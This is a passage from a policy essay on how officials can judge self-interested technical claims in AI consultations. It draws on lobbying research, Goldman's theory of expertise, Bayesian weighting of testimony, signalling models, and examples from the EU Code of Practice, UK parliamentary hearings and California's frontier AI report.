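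Besides submitting comments, interest groups can influence a rule by directly lobbying the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews many draft rules. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), Haeder and Yackee describe using plagiarism software to compare drafts before and after this review. The text tended to change more when there was more lobbying, and rules were likely to change significantly when only business groups lobbied. They found no similarly strong effect when only public interest groups lobbied, but there were just a handful of such cases.

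### The AI Action Plan and the replies

Few US consultations on AI produce both a proposed rule and a final one to compare. Karakanta and colleagues instead compared the topics in the replies to the White House's 2025 request with those in the AI Action Plan that followed. They conclude that the Plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development, and represents individuals' concerns less well. For example, the written Plan does not mention copyright, which nearly all the individuals had raised.

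A document can share a topic with a submission without agreeing with it. A program that counts topics would match a passage on national security to both Anthropic's submission and Meta's, although the two companies drew opposite conclusions about open models. The Plan gave each company some of what it wanted, since it encouraged open-weight models and also called for testing the most capable models for security risks.

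The government had also set its direction in President Trump's executive order of January 2025, before it asked for comments. Companies could read the order and write about the White House's existing priorities. Their topics would then match the Plan even if no official had read their submissions.

The same problem affects individual policies. The Plan does not bind federal agencies, but IAPP points out that the accompanying executive orders do, and one of them speeds up permits for data centres. That order may not stem from Anthropic's request for more electricity, because Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, weeks before the consultation opened.

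### The drafts of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice offers better material because there are several versions of the text. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Three disputes over testing ended differently:

| Issue | Request | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
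| Outside evaluation of the most capable models | Microsoft wanted it to be optional | Required, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, or if the provider searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none |
| Harmful manipulation | Microsoft wanted it off the list of risks that every provider must assess | Still on the list |
| Large-scale discrimination | CDT wanted it on the list | Not on the list, although providers must also look for other risks, including to fundamental rights |

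The first draft had included discrimination among the systemic risks, so campaigners lost a provision they had at the start. Microsoft lost on manipulation. It also wanted evaluation to be optional and did not get that, though the exception for providers who can't find an evaluator partly meets its complaint that there are too few evaluators. Three disputes are too few to say who won overall.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, wrote that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules on advanced AI. Their report was based on interviews and lobbying papers. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the two groups found companies developing large models attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen US companies took part, including Google, Microsoft,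 Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society groups, publishers and small firms were mostly limited to voting for questions and comments with emojis on an online platform.

A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for providers. However, the Commission had announced the workshops at the start, and there was a reason to hold them, since the providers would have to follow the Code and knew most about how their models worked.

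The complaint about the final weeks is more serious. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in June that a few leading US companies had been allowed to see the latest version when others had not. If so, those companies could make feasibility claims about specific clauses that nobody outside could check or answer. Nemitz is a former Commission director and Oueslati works for a think tank on AI governance, but their opinion article does not explain how they know.

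They also argue that the companies had leverage. Some officials measured the Code's success by the number of signatures, so a company could bargain by threatening not to sign. Such threats can change a text even if nobody believes the company's technical claims.

*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (Chatham House, 2025) reports that Google signed the code but warned that the EU's rules risked slowing AI development in Europe, while Meta refused to sign, complaining of "over-reach". These statements are weak evidence of whether the companies got what they wanted, because companies have reason to complain about a rule even when it is milder than they feared. Chatham House adds that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily. A fast, technical process favours organisations with specialist staff, even if everyone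 is invited.

### What would show that a group caused a change?

Political scientists have long warned against inferring influence from a match between what a group wanted and what it got. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that generations of research have found such correlations and that capture remains very difficult to demonstrate. Their definition, as quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, says that capture directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A researcher therefore has to show that the industry made the rule better for itself and worse for the public.

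Matches are common partly because proposals change so much. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* reports that figure for US rules. The EPA revised about half of its proposed obligations, by Fan and Yao's count. At that rate, a company that objected to ten obligations could expect about five to change even if nobody read its comment, though not always in the way it wanted.

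Several kinds of evidence would make a stronger case:

- Dated drafts can show whether the change came after the request. They would quickly rule out some claims of influence.
- Unusual wording that appears first in a submission and then in the rule suggests copying, unless both took it from an earlier document.
- Internal notes or minutes can record why officials made the change. For a technical claim this is the most useful evidence, because officials may have been persuaded by the claim or may simply have wanted the company's support.
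- The other submissions can show who else asked for the same thing. If a company, a university and a charity all did, the company's influence is hard to isolate.
- Similar clauses that the company did not mention provide a comparison. If officials softened those too, they were probably softening the whole text.

ProMarket suggests comparing an agency's decision with what the legislature intended, which courts already do. CDT made this kind of argument when it objected to leaving discrimination off the Code's list. A mismatch between the decision and the intent would show that something went wrong, but not who was responsible.

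Influence can also improve a rule, as it may have done when the EU softened the AI Act's "free of errors" requirement.

The Commission probably holds the most useful evidence on the Code, including records of the workshops with providers and of who received the last unpublished draft. EU citizens have a legal right to request such documents, but the Commission can withhold parts to protect commercial interests or its own decision-making.

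## How far should an official believe an interested party?

An official who reads two contradictory claims about an AI test often cannot tell which is right, and has no time to learn the engineering before deciding. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two approaches. Novices can assess the issue themselves, which is unpromising because the experts know so much more, or they can assess how reliable the experts are.

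The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second route. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind. Goldman replies that someone who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have grounds for thinking that those reasons are better than a rival's. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. That principle doesn't help an official with two contradictory submissions, who cannot believe both.

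### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts:

- the arguments that each expert makes and the answers each gives to the other
- agreement from further experts
- other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman does not discuss AI, and some of the five work much better on AI submissions than others.

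Goldman separates the "esoteric" statements in an argument, whose truth a novice cannot establish, from the "exoteric" ones, which a novice may be able to check. Submissions about AI contain both. An official probably can't judge whether a model's internal activity shows that it is planning something, but can check whether a submission dropped the words "in our tests" from a quotation.

A novice who can't judge the experts' esoteric statements can still watch how they argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on how quick and polished the answers are, because well-coached witnesses can give quick, polished answers too.

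A written consultation rarely produces such an exchange. Most respondents write to the same deadline, so an argument may go unanswered only because nobody else saw it in time. The Commons business committee's hearings with former and current employees of AI companies came closer to Goldman's debate.

Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, since the people who award it certify that the holder has mastered methods and facts they accept themselves. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the methods and facts its field accepts. AI evaluation is so young that there is little settled knowledge to certify, which supports Microsoft's objection to requiring outside assessors to have a PhD.

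A signatory's credentials also don't guarantee that every sentence in a letter is true. Yann LeCun and John Carmack were well qualified to spot the false claim in the "black box" letter, but both signed it.

Goldman's rule about interests is narrow. If a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing between them, the novice should trust the other expert more. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

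In AI consultations, the official will seldom find an expert with no stake. Goldman is more worried about biases that affect a whole field, because outsiders can hardly see them. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves. For example, people who design capability evaluations, whether for a company or a charity, gain if governments decide that evaluations are essential, and they are also the people an official would naturally ask whether evaluations work.

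Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can check some claims later even if they can't assess them now. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A track record is most impressive if the questions had many possible answers, because lucky guesses are then unlikely.

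By this standard, AI submitters have little record to judge, since many of their predictions are too vague to score. Feasibility claims would be more useful, because if a government imposes a duty that a company called impossible, everyone can later see whether the company complies. However, if the objection succeeds, the claim is never tested, so the company's record will include only the objections that officials rejected.

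A large consultation produces plenty of agreement, but the value of that agreement as evidence depends on how people reached it.

### How much should one statement change an official's mind?

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for changing a belief in response to evidence. For testimony, the official compares how likely the party would be to make the statement if it were true with how likely the party would be to make it if it were false:

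> odds after the statement = odds before it × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the statement should change nothing.

The percentages in this example are invented. An official thinks a proposed testing duty is equally likely to be feasible or infeasible. A firm that would have to carry it out says it is infeasible. The firm would say this 95% of the time if the duty were infeasible and 70% of the time if it were feasible. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.36, so the official's belief that the duty is infeasible should rise from 50% to only about 58%.

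In 200 such disputes, the duty would be infeasible in 100 and feasible in 100. The firm would object in 95 of the infeasible cases and 70 of the feasible ones, so 95 of its 165 objections would be correct.

An engineering institute with less at stake might object to 60% of infeasible duties and 10% of feasible ones. It misses more infeasible duties than the firm does, but its objection raises the official's belief that a duty is infeasible to about 86%, because it seldom objects to feasible ones.

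| Source | Objects if infeasible | Objects if feasible | Belief in infeasibility after an objection | Belief in infeasibility after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Institute | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Outsider who is guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows that an official can learn a lot from a firm that doesn't object. This firm objects to most duties, so its silence is stronger evidence that a duty is feasible than the institute's silence. An open admission from the firm that it could comply would be useful for the same reason.

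It can be hard to tell when an AI developer's statement is an admission against its own interests. A company that warns that its model is dangerous invites regulation, but it also advertises the model's capability and may build support for rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. An official who treats every such warning as an admission will give some of them too much weight.

The official's starting belief also matters. If the official had initially thought there was only a 10% chance that the duty was infeasible, the firm's objection would raise this to 13% and the institute's would raise it to 40%.

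Nobody has measured these rates for real submitters, so an official can only guess at them. Still, the firm's objection alone is not strong evidence, whether the firm would object to 50% or 90% of feasible duties. If the official starts with an even chance that a duty is infeasible, the objection raises it to 66% in the first case and 51% in the second.

The rule depends only on how often the firm makes mistaken objections, so it applies even if nobody is lying. Those objections could all come from engineers who sincerely believe that the duty would be a disaster.

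The same firm can also be a weak source for one statement and a strong source for another. A firm can easily claim that a duty is infeasible whether or not it is true. Suppose the firm instead provides records of three failed attempts to run the required test, and that it would produce such records 40% of the time if the duty were infeasible but only 5% of the time if it were feasible. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and the official's belief that the duty is infeasible should rise from 50% to about 89%.

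### Why ten submissions may count as one

If ten firms like the one in the example each independently concluded that the duty was infeasible, the official could multiply their likelihood ratios of 1.36 to get about 21, which would raise an even chance to about 95%. Ten copies of one firm's letter would raise it only to 58%, the same as a single letter.

Goldman shows why by breaking the evidence from two sources into two parts. One part is the likelihood ratio for the first source. The other is a second ratio:

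> chance that the second source agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ chance that it agrees if the claim is false

If the second source always repeats the first, the chance that it repeats a claim is 100% whether the claim is true or false. The ratio of those two chances is 1, so the repetition adds no evidence. The same is true if the second source repeats the first 80% of the time regardless of the facts. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

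A second source adds evidence only if it would be less likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong than when it is right. It might have run its own experiment, for instance, or checked the first source's reasoning for flaws and found none. If a second firm would sign the first firm's letter 90% of the time when the claim is true and 75% when it is false, its signature would raise the official's confidence in the claim from 58% to about 62%.

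Shared wording, like that in ServiceNow's and Johnson & Johnson's replies to the White House, is the easiest sign of dependence to spot. Shared funding is harder to notice, because five think tanks with the same corporate donor may sincerely write quite different papers. But if the donor supports only groups that already agree with it, their agreement mostly reflects which groups it chose to fund.

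Warnings of danger can also share a source. An official who counted every document citing the classroom exercise on chatbots and biological weapons as a separate warning would have counted the same exercise many times.

An official probably should not assume that two submissions about AI are independent just because nothing suggests otherwise, since many rely on tests from a few laboratories and evaluators. The philosopher John Pollock proposed a similar default to Goldman, who rejected it because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person.

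In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. People who follow an expert can add information if they choose the expert well. For example, a hospital association might read several reports on AI in medicine and endorse the one by the team whose earlier findings had held up. Even without doing any tests, the association would probably be less likely to endorse a bad report than a good one. In Goldman's terms, a company that signs whatever its trade association sends round is a non-discriminating reflector, but the hospital association is not.

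One better source can outweigh several that agree independently. If five of the firms independently call the duty infeasible, their combined ratio is about 4.6. Suppose another institute says the duty is feasible, and that it would say this 60% of the time about a feasible duty and 10% of the time about an infeasible one. Its statement has a ratio of 6 in the other direction, so the official should put the probability that the duty is infeasible at about 43%, leaning slightly towards the institute.

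### When nobody can check the claim

The Bayesian rule takes the speaker's habits as given. Economists study where those habits come from, especially how people speak when they know the listener will allow for their interests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two types. In models of verifiable disclosure, people can withhold information but cannot lie. In models of "cheap talk", they can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot check it.

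*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic study of cheap talk. Its standard example fits a dispute over a testing duty fairly well. A developer knows how heavy the burden would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the official knows only that every value is equally likely. The official wants to grant exactly as much leniency as the burden justifies. The developer wants slightly more, by an amount *b*. Each is worse off the further the decision is from what they want.

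If the official believed exact figures, the developer would exaggerate each one. The official would then start to discount them, the developer would exaggerate more, and soon the official could learn nothing from exact figures.

Rough statements can still be credible. If *b* is 0.1, the developer can say "light" when the burden is below 0.3 and "heavy" when it is above, and the official will believe it. The official then sets leniency at the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer with a true burden of 0.2 wants leniency of 0.3. Saying "light" gets it 0.15 too little, but saying "heavy" would get it 0.35 too much, so it tells the truth.

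The number of distinguishable messages, *N*, is limited by the size of the bias:

> 2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

With a bias of 1/20, at most three messages are possible, because three give 0.6 and four give 1.2, which is over the limit. The official can therefore learn at most whether the burden is light, medium or heavy. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two messages are too many, so the official learns nothing.

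The three ranges are also unequal. With a bias of 1/20, "light" covers burdens up to about 0.13, "medium" covers burdens from there to about 0.47, and "heavy" covers the rest, which is more than half the scale. The developer's words are vaguest in the direction it wants to push the official. If a strongly interested party writes that a test would cost €4.2 million and nobody can check the figure, the official should perhaps take it to mean only that the cost is high.

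This result depends on the developer possibly getting more leniency than it wants. That is possible, since some companies worry that customers will not buy AI they don't trust, and others want stricter rules for their rivals. But a firm that would prefer no rule at all never has a reason to say "light". It is like the job applicant in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture who will always claim to be a good employee when asked.

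The official in the model also knows the size of the developer's bias, which few real officials do. The model assumes that false statements carry no penalty, but a real company may lose influence if an official catches it in one.

### When rivals can expose each other

If a developer can stay silent but cannot lie, the official may learn a great deal even from a biased source. Suppose five developers run the same safety test and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. If none of them publishes its score, the official will assume each scored the average, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 will publish to show they are better than that. The average of the rest then falls to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the developer with 2 publishes. Only the developer with 1 stays silent, so the official can infer its score too.

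Economists call this process unravelling. It can break down in several ways that matter for AI:

- **Publishing may cost too much.** According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost does not prevent full disclosure unless some people would be better off if others assumed the worst about them. If publishing would help competitors enough, a developer might hide even good results, so an official can't safely treat redactions such as Anthropic's as bad news.
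- **The official may have too few options.** *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that full disclosure depends on a listener who can adjust the decision in fine steps. A regulator who can only approve or block a model may approve two silent developers because the average risk seems acceptable. The safer one gains nothing by publishing, since it already has approval, and the more dangerous one can hide behind it.
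- **The developer may have no results.** A company that never ran the test has nothing to disclose, and an official may be unable to tell it apart from a company with something to hide. A developer that expects bad news could also avoid running the test.

In the five-developer example, the official must be sceptical and know what is missing. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between interested parties can make up for a less sophisticated decision-maker. If leaving out a fact would lead the official to the wrong decision, a party on the other side has a reason to supply it.

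An official can rely on competing parties to reveal the truth only under demanding conditions. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) explains that the parties must be well informed and that the consequences of misreporting must be bad enough to deter it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) adds that the parties' interests must also meet restrictive conditions. Roughly, whenever one party would gain by misleading the official, another must gain by correcting the record.

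AI consultations meet these conditions for some claims. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and repeat a published test, so a campaign group can report the failure if a developer exaggerates the model's safety, and the developer can publish the full results if the group exaggerates the danger. Either side can also check and correct claims about what a public document says.

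An official can't rely on other interested parties to correct a developer's claims about its unpublished tests or costs. A campaign group may want to correct the record, but it can't disclose a result it has never seen. Rival developers know more about the technology, but they don't know each other's internal results either, and on some questions they share the same interest. If every large developer opposes compulsory outside testing, none of them has much reason to reveal that it would be cheap. Former employees can partly make up for this because they know facts that their old employer would prefer to keep private, though their knowledge gradually goes out of date.

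In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, adding more parties never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. Each party can run any experiment at no cost, and can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. This depends on the decision-maker absorbing every result, whereas Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture is about officials who can't.

Adding sources can also do harm if the new ones can misstate the facts. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) study sources that can lie but face larger penalties for bigger lies, such as lost reputation. A second source with the opposite bias can expose the first, but it can also add distortions. In the outcomes they consider most plausible, the second source improves the official's decision if its penalties for lying are large enough. In another outcome of the model, a sufficiently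 sceptical official learns almost everything from a single biased source and may do better without a second one.

A new opponent is therefore most useful if it has a reputation to lose. A campaign group that will reply to many more consultations probably has more to lose than one set up to fight a single bill. In most consultations, though, nobody checks the claims, so even a long-established group may risk very little.

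Vaccari finds it implausible that opposing sides will reveal everything they know when the penalty for lying is bearable. Both tell the truth in extreme cases, where a lie big enough to change the decision would bring too heavy a penalty, but sometimes misreport in closer ones. For AI, this suggests that officials should expect the least reliable submissions on borderline questions, where they most need advice.

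The experimental evidence is also mixed. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson ran a laboratory game in which several people advised one decision-maker. Although the decision-maker could generally learn everything in theory, the advisers exaggerated, and the decision-makers, who used various rules of thumb, usually learned only part of the truth.

### Is it fair to discount a claim because of who makes it?

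A common complaint is that discounting a claim because its source has an interest judges the speaker and ignores the argument. The complaint is correct for any claim the official can check directly, because a true sentence remains true when a tobacco company writes it. Officials could check the objection to the EU's "free of errors" requirement directly, so the companies' motives made no difference.

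Most technical submissions also contain claims that the official has to take on trust, such as how often a test failed last year. For these claims, the submitter's reliability is part of the evidence. The submitter's interest matters even if every stated fact is accurate, because the submitter chooses which facts to include. An official who knows what a company wants can guess which results it might have left out and ask for them.

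This supports using a party's interest to decide how much checking its claim needs, but not to conclude that the claim is false. An official who takes a firm's objection as proof of the opposite is being unfair and also getting the probability wrong, since even the invented firm's objection made infeasibility slightly more likely.

Another complaint is that campaigners and academics have interests too. They do, and officials who discount only commercial interests, which are usually the easiest to see, will give everyone else too much credit.

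The same rule should therefore apply to all of them, but officials need not discount every group's claims equally. A campaign group might warn about 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. Its warning should then raise an official's estimate that a model is dangerous only from 50% to 52%. Another group that often reports that a model passed its tests could deserve much more trust. Officials have to judge this by what each group has said before, which is a better guide than the label "nonprofit".

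An official cannot cancel out two opposite biases by splitting the difference, because the midpoint would favour the side that exaggerates more. If a campaign group says that a test costs €100,000 and a developer says €10 million, the midpoint is just over €5 million, and nearly all of it comes from the developer's number.

The most serious objection is that the best-informed people often have the most at stake. A developer's engineers may be the only people who have run a particular test on a particular model. An official who listened only to people with no stake would hear from many who are guessing, and a guess ranks below the biased firm's objection in the earlier table.

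Officials who ignore interested parties could also make them less informative. Vaccari notes that models of cheap talk can have "babbling" outcomes, in which messages carry no information. If officials disregard whatever developers write, developers have little reason to write carefully, and the distrust becomes justified.

An official can often learn more from a company by asking for facts that can be checked against records. Almost every firm that dislikes a testing duty will answer "no" when asked whether the duty is feasible. The firm would find it harder to mislead an official who asked how many staff hours its last three tests took and requested the records.

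## What procedures help governments check technical claims?

An official who wants checkable claims has to ask for them when the consultation opens, because most people answer only the questions on the form. In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned three experts to report on rules for the most advanced AI models, and their working group invited comments on a draft in March 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reprints the feedback form. The form required only an email address. One of the five optional questions was for listing published resources, but the form had no questions about which claim a resource supported, how sure the respondent was or who had paid for the work.

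### Sources, confidence and funding

A better form would ask for the source and page number of each technical claim, the conditions under which it holds, the writer's confidence as a percentage, and what evidence would change the writer's mind. Someone citing the invented network test might write: "Model A took over an undefended practice network in 6 of 20 attempts (test report, page 12). I am 60% confident that it could take over a typical small company's network." The official can check the first sentence against the report and see that the second is a judgement.

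Most of the work falls on the people who write submissions, and it is a heavier burden for a small charity than for a company with a policy department. A government could exempt anyone who makes no technical claims. Given how long the tobacco researchers needed, officials could not check every claim, but they could check ten at random from each long submission. Ten checks will find at least one claim that misstates its source 89% of the time if one claim in five does so, and 40% of the time if one in twenty does.

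Checking that a reference is correct does not show whether the cited study is sound. Submitters who are asked to state their confidence can write "95%" beside every claim without consequence, unless someone keeps the forms and later compares the percentages with what happened.

Disclosing funding takes only a few lines on a form, but people leave things out. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI firms, had company ties that the article did not list. A note was later added saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the California report, whose title page lists her affiliation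 as Stanford University but not the AI company she co-founded, World Labs. The arguments in both documents may be sound, but an official assessing them would want to know about these ties.

Officials can have conflicts of interest too. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. She objected that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, and called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations, but did not allege that any had.

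Disclosure alone does not correct for bias, and it can also make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

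### Letting others reply

The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, routinely sets a second deadline for "reply comments" so that respondents can answer one another. An AI consultation could do the same, with a page limit and a rule that each reply must name the claim it disputes.

A second round for replies adds several weeks and more paperwork, which favours groups with staff to spare. A party can also save its best evidence for that round, when it is too late for anyone to respond. And other parties cannot use their replies to correct a claim about tests that only the developer has seen.

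California could not have held such a round, because its working group had promised not to publish individual replies. Confidentiality may have encouraged frankness, but it prevented universities and companies from correcting each other's claims unless whoever made the claim chose to publish it.

Officials can use structured expert judgement to estimate numbers that nobody knows, such as how often a test misses a dangerous model. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers already know. An expert might give ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If they contain it only half the time, that expert's opinion counts for less in the group's final estimate. Preparing good questions takes weeks, and in AI few questions with known answers closely resemble the unanswered ones. The method also can't make experts' estimates independent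 if they have all read the same few papers.

### How MPs questioned the companies and their critics

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies to a hearing in October 2026, a procedure similar to a round of replies. It published the invitation letters on 22 September, three weeks before the hearing date. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether the law should require safety testing before release and whether firms would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. This notice gave the companies time to prepare evidence, but also to rehearse their answers.

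According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), four researchers, including the former employees, spoke at 2 p.m., the four companies followed at 3 p.m., and the director of the AI Security Institute appeared with two senior civil servants at 4 p.m.

Some testimony concerned how companies edit their own claims. According to Koopman, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that some internal research and forecasts had stayed unpublished. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance within the company to calling its technology "dangerous". He added that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. MPs can tell from that caveat how old his knowledge is, and few written submissions include anything like it.

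The order of the panels was sensible, because the companies could answer their critics within the hour and the government's testers could comment on both. But each panel had about an hour, or about 15 minutes for each of the four company witnesses. Three of those four had "policy" in their job titles, so an MP who wanted to know how a test worked probably couldn't ask anyone who had run it. The critics also had no chance to respond to the companies.

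MPs can get more technical help from specialist advisers, who could suggest questions before a hearing and point out when a witness has avoided one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, has the power to appoint such advisers.

The committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks after the hearing. It states without qualification that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". A footnote lists the numbers of the questions whose answers support this, so readers can check them in the transcript, which is more than most consultation digests offer. The numbers range from 6 to 23, and the evidence ran to at least question 199, so the answers almost certainly came from the first panel. The claim may well be right, but the footnote cites the opinions of people worried about AI, not a measurement or the companies' replies.

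In its summary, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as the third of ten gaps in UK policy. It also notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company's safety assessment differs from a public one. MPs can support verification without deciding whether the companies or their critics are right, because a good check would help whichever side is telling the truth. The committee leaves the Government, which answers to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

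The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has also kept the inquiry open. It plans to revisit unanswered questions and test the accounts of government, regulators and industry against independent evidence, a follow-up stage that consultations with a fixed closing date lack. As an early step, it requested the unredacted METR assessment of Anthropic in December.

### Independent testing

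Testing a model is the most direct way to check a claim about what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models, often before release. In an April 2026 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. Its staff can also tell officials how many hours a test took, which helps in checking claims about feasibility.

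*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities since 2023, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The institute has attracted skilled staff on salaries below those in the private sector. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so Anthropic was able to refuse in 2026. Computer Weekly had already reported in 2024 that MPs were worried by suggestions that companies had not given the institute the unreleased models they had agreed to share.

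The institute depends on companies' goodwill for access, which could also affect what it publishes, since a company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. There is no evidence that the institute has softened a result for this reason, but a legal right to access would remove the incentive to do so.

In the United States, the main concern is who chooses the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies select. It proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund, and the clearinghouse could assign an assessor to each model. Assessors would then have less reason to please developers in the hope of being hired again.

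Government testers shouldn't be trusted automatically either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", and a public institute that published a verdict without its methods would be asking readers for the same faith. Bommasani and colleagues want readers of any outside test to know how long the testers had, how much access they had, whether the developer paid them and whether it limited what they could disclose. They mention OpenAI's o3 model and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded the problems, but Epoch disclosed this only around the time OpenAI announced o3's score.

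Governments can also get more testing without hiring anyone. Many companies' terms of service forbid safety research on their models, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor" that would protect good-faith testing. This protection would cost the state little, but it would cover only models that outsiders can already use.

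The EU has a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests. By default, the AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model below that threshold that it considers just as risky. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, which can be fined for answering falsely.

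That power could turn a loose claim in a consultation into a statement with a penalty attached. However, the panel exists to help enforce the Act, so it will not routinely read consultation replies, and the Commission can decline to act on its recommendations. The panel also needs experts who know the newest models well but do not work for the companies that make them, and few such people exist.

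### What California did with its feedback

California's working group was more open than most about what it did with comments. Twenty-four named experts reviewed the draft, and the public then had three weeks to comment. The group received over 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final report, published in June 2025, has a chapter on the criticisms and the changes to each section.

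Readers can follow the argument fairly well on one issue, the use of training compute thresholds. Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Some respondents found such thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly, but all who discussed them agreed that they had significant flaws. The group strengthened its criticism of relying on training compute alone in the final version.

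Elsewhere, it is harder to trace how feedback affected the draft. Some respondents argued that AI companies are more cooperative than the tobacco and fossil fuel companies to which the draft compared them. The group wrote that it "maintains different views on many of these critiques", but did not specify which ones or explain why. The chapter attributes the revisions jointly to further review, feedback and the pace of change in AI, so readers cannot tell which comment led to which edit. To stay brief, it also omits respondents' praise, although an official might want to know who supported a proposal and why.

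A fuller record would have one entry per technical claim, giving its source, the decision, the reason and the evidence that would reverse the decision. If 60 submissions contained 200 different claims and each entry took half an hour, the work would take 100 hours, or under three weeks for one person. For a consultation with 10,000 replies, officials would first have to group identical claims. To keep the records from becoming mainly a defence against legal challenges, the agency could have the technical staff who assessed each claim write its entry.

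California has since put part of the report's "trust but verify" approach into law. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require outside audits, so it relies more on developers' own reports than on verification. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Three contributors to the 2025 report also worked on that study, so its support for the approach is not independent.

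### How much evidence should a government require first?

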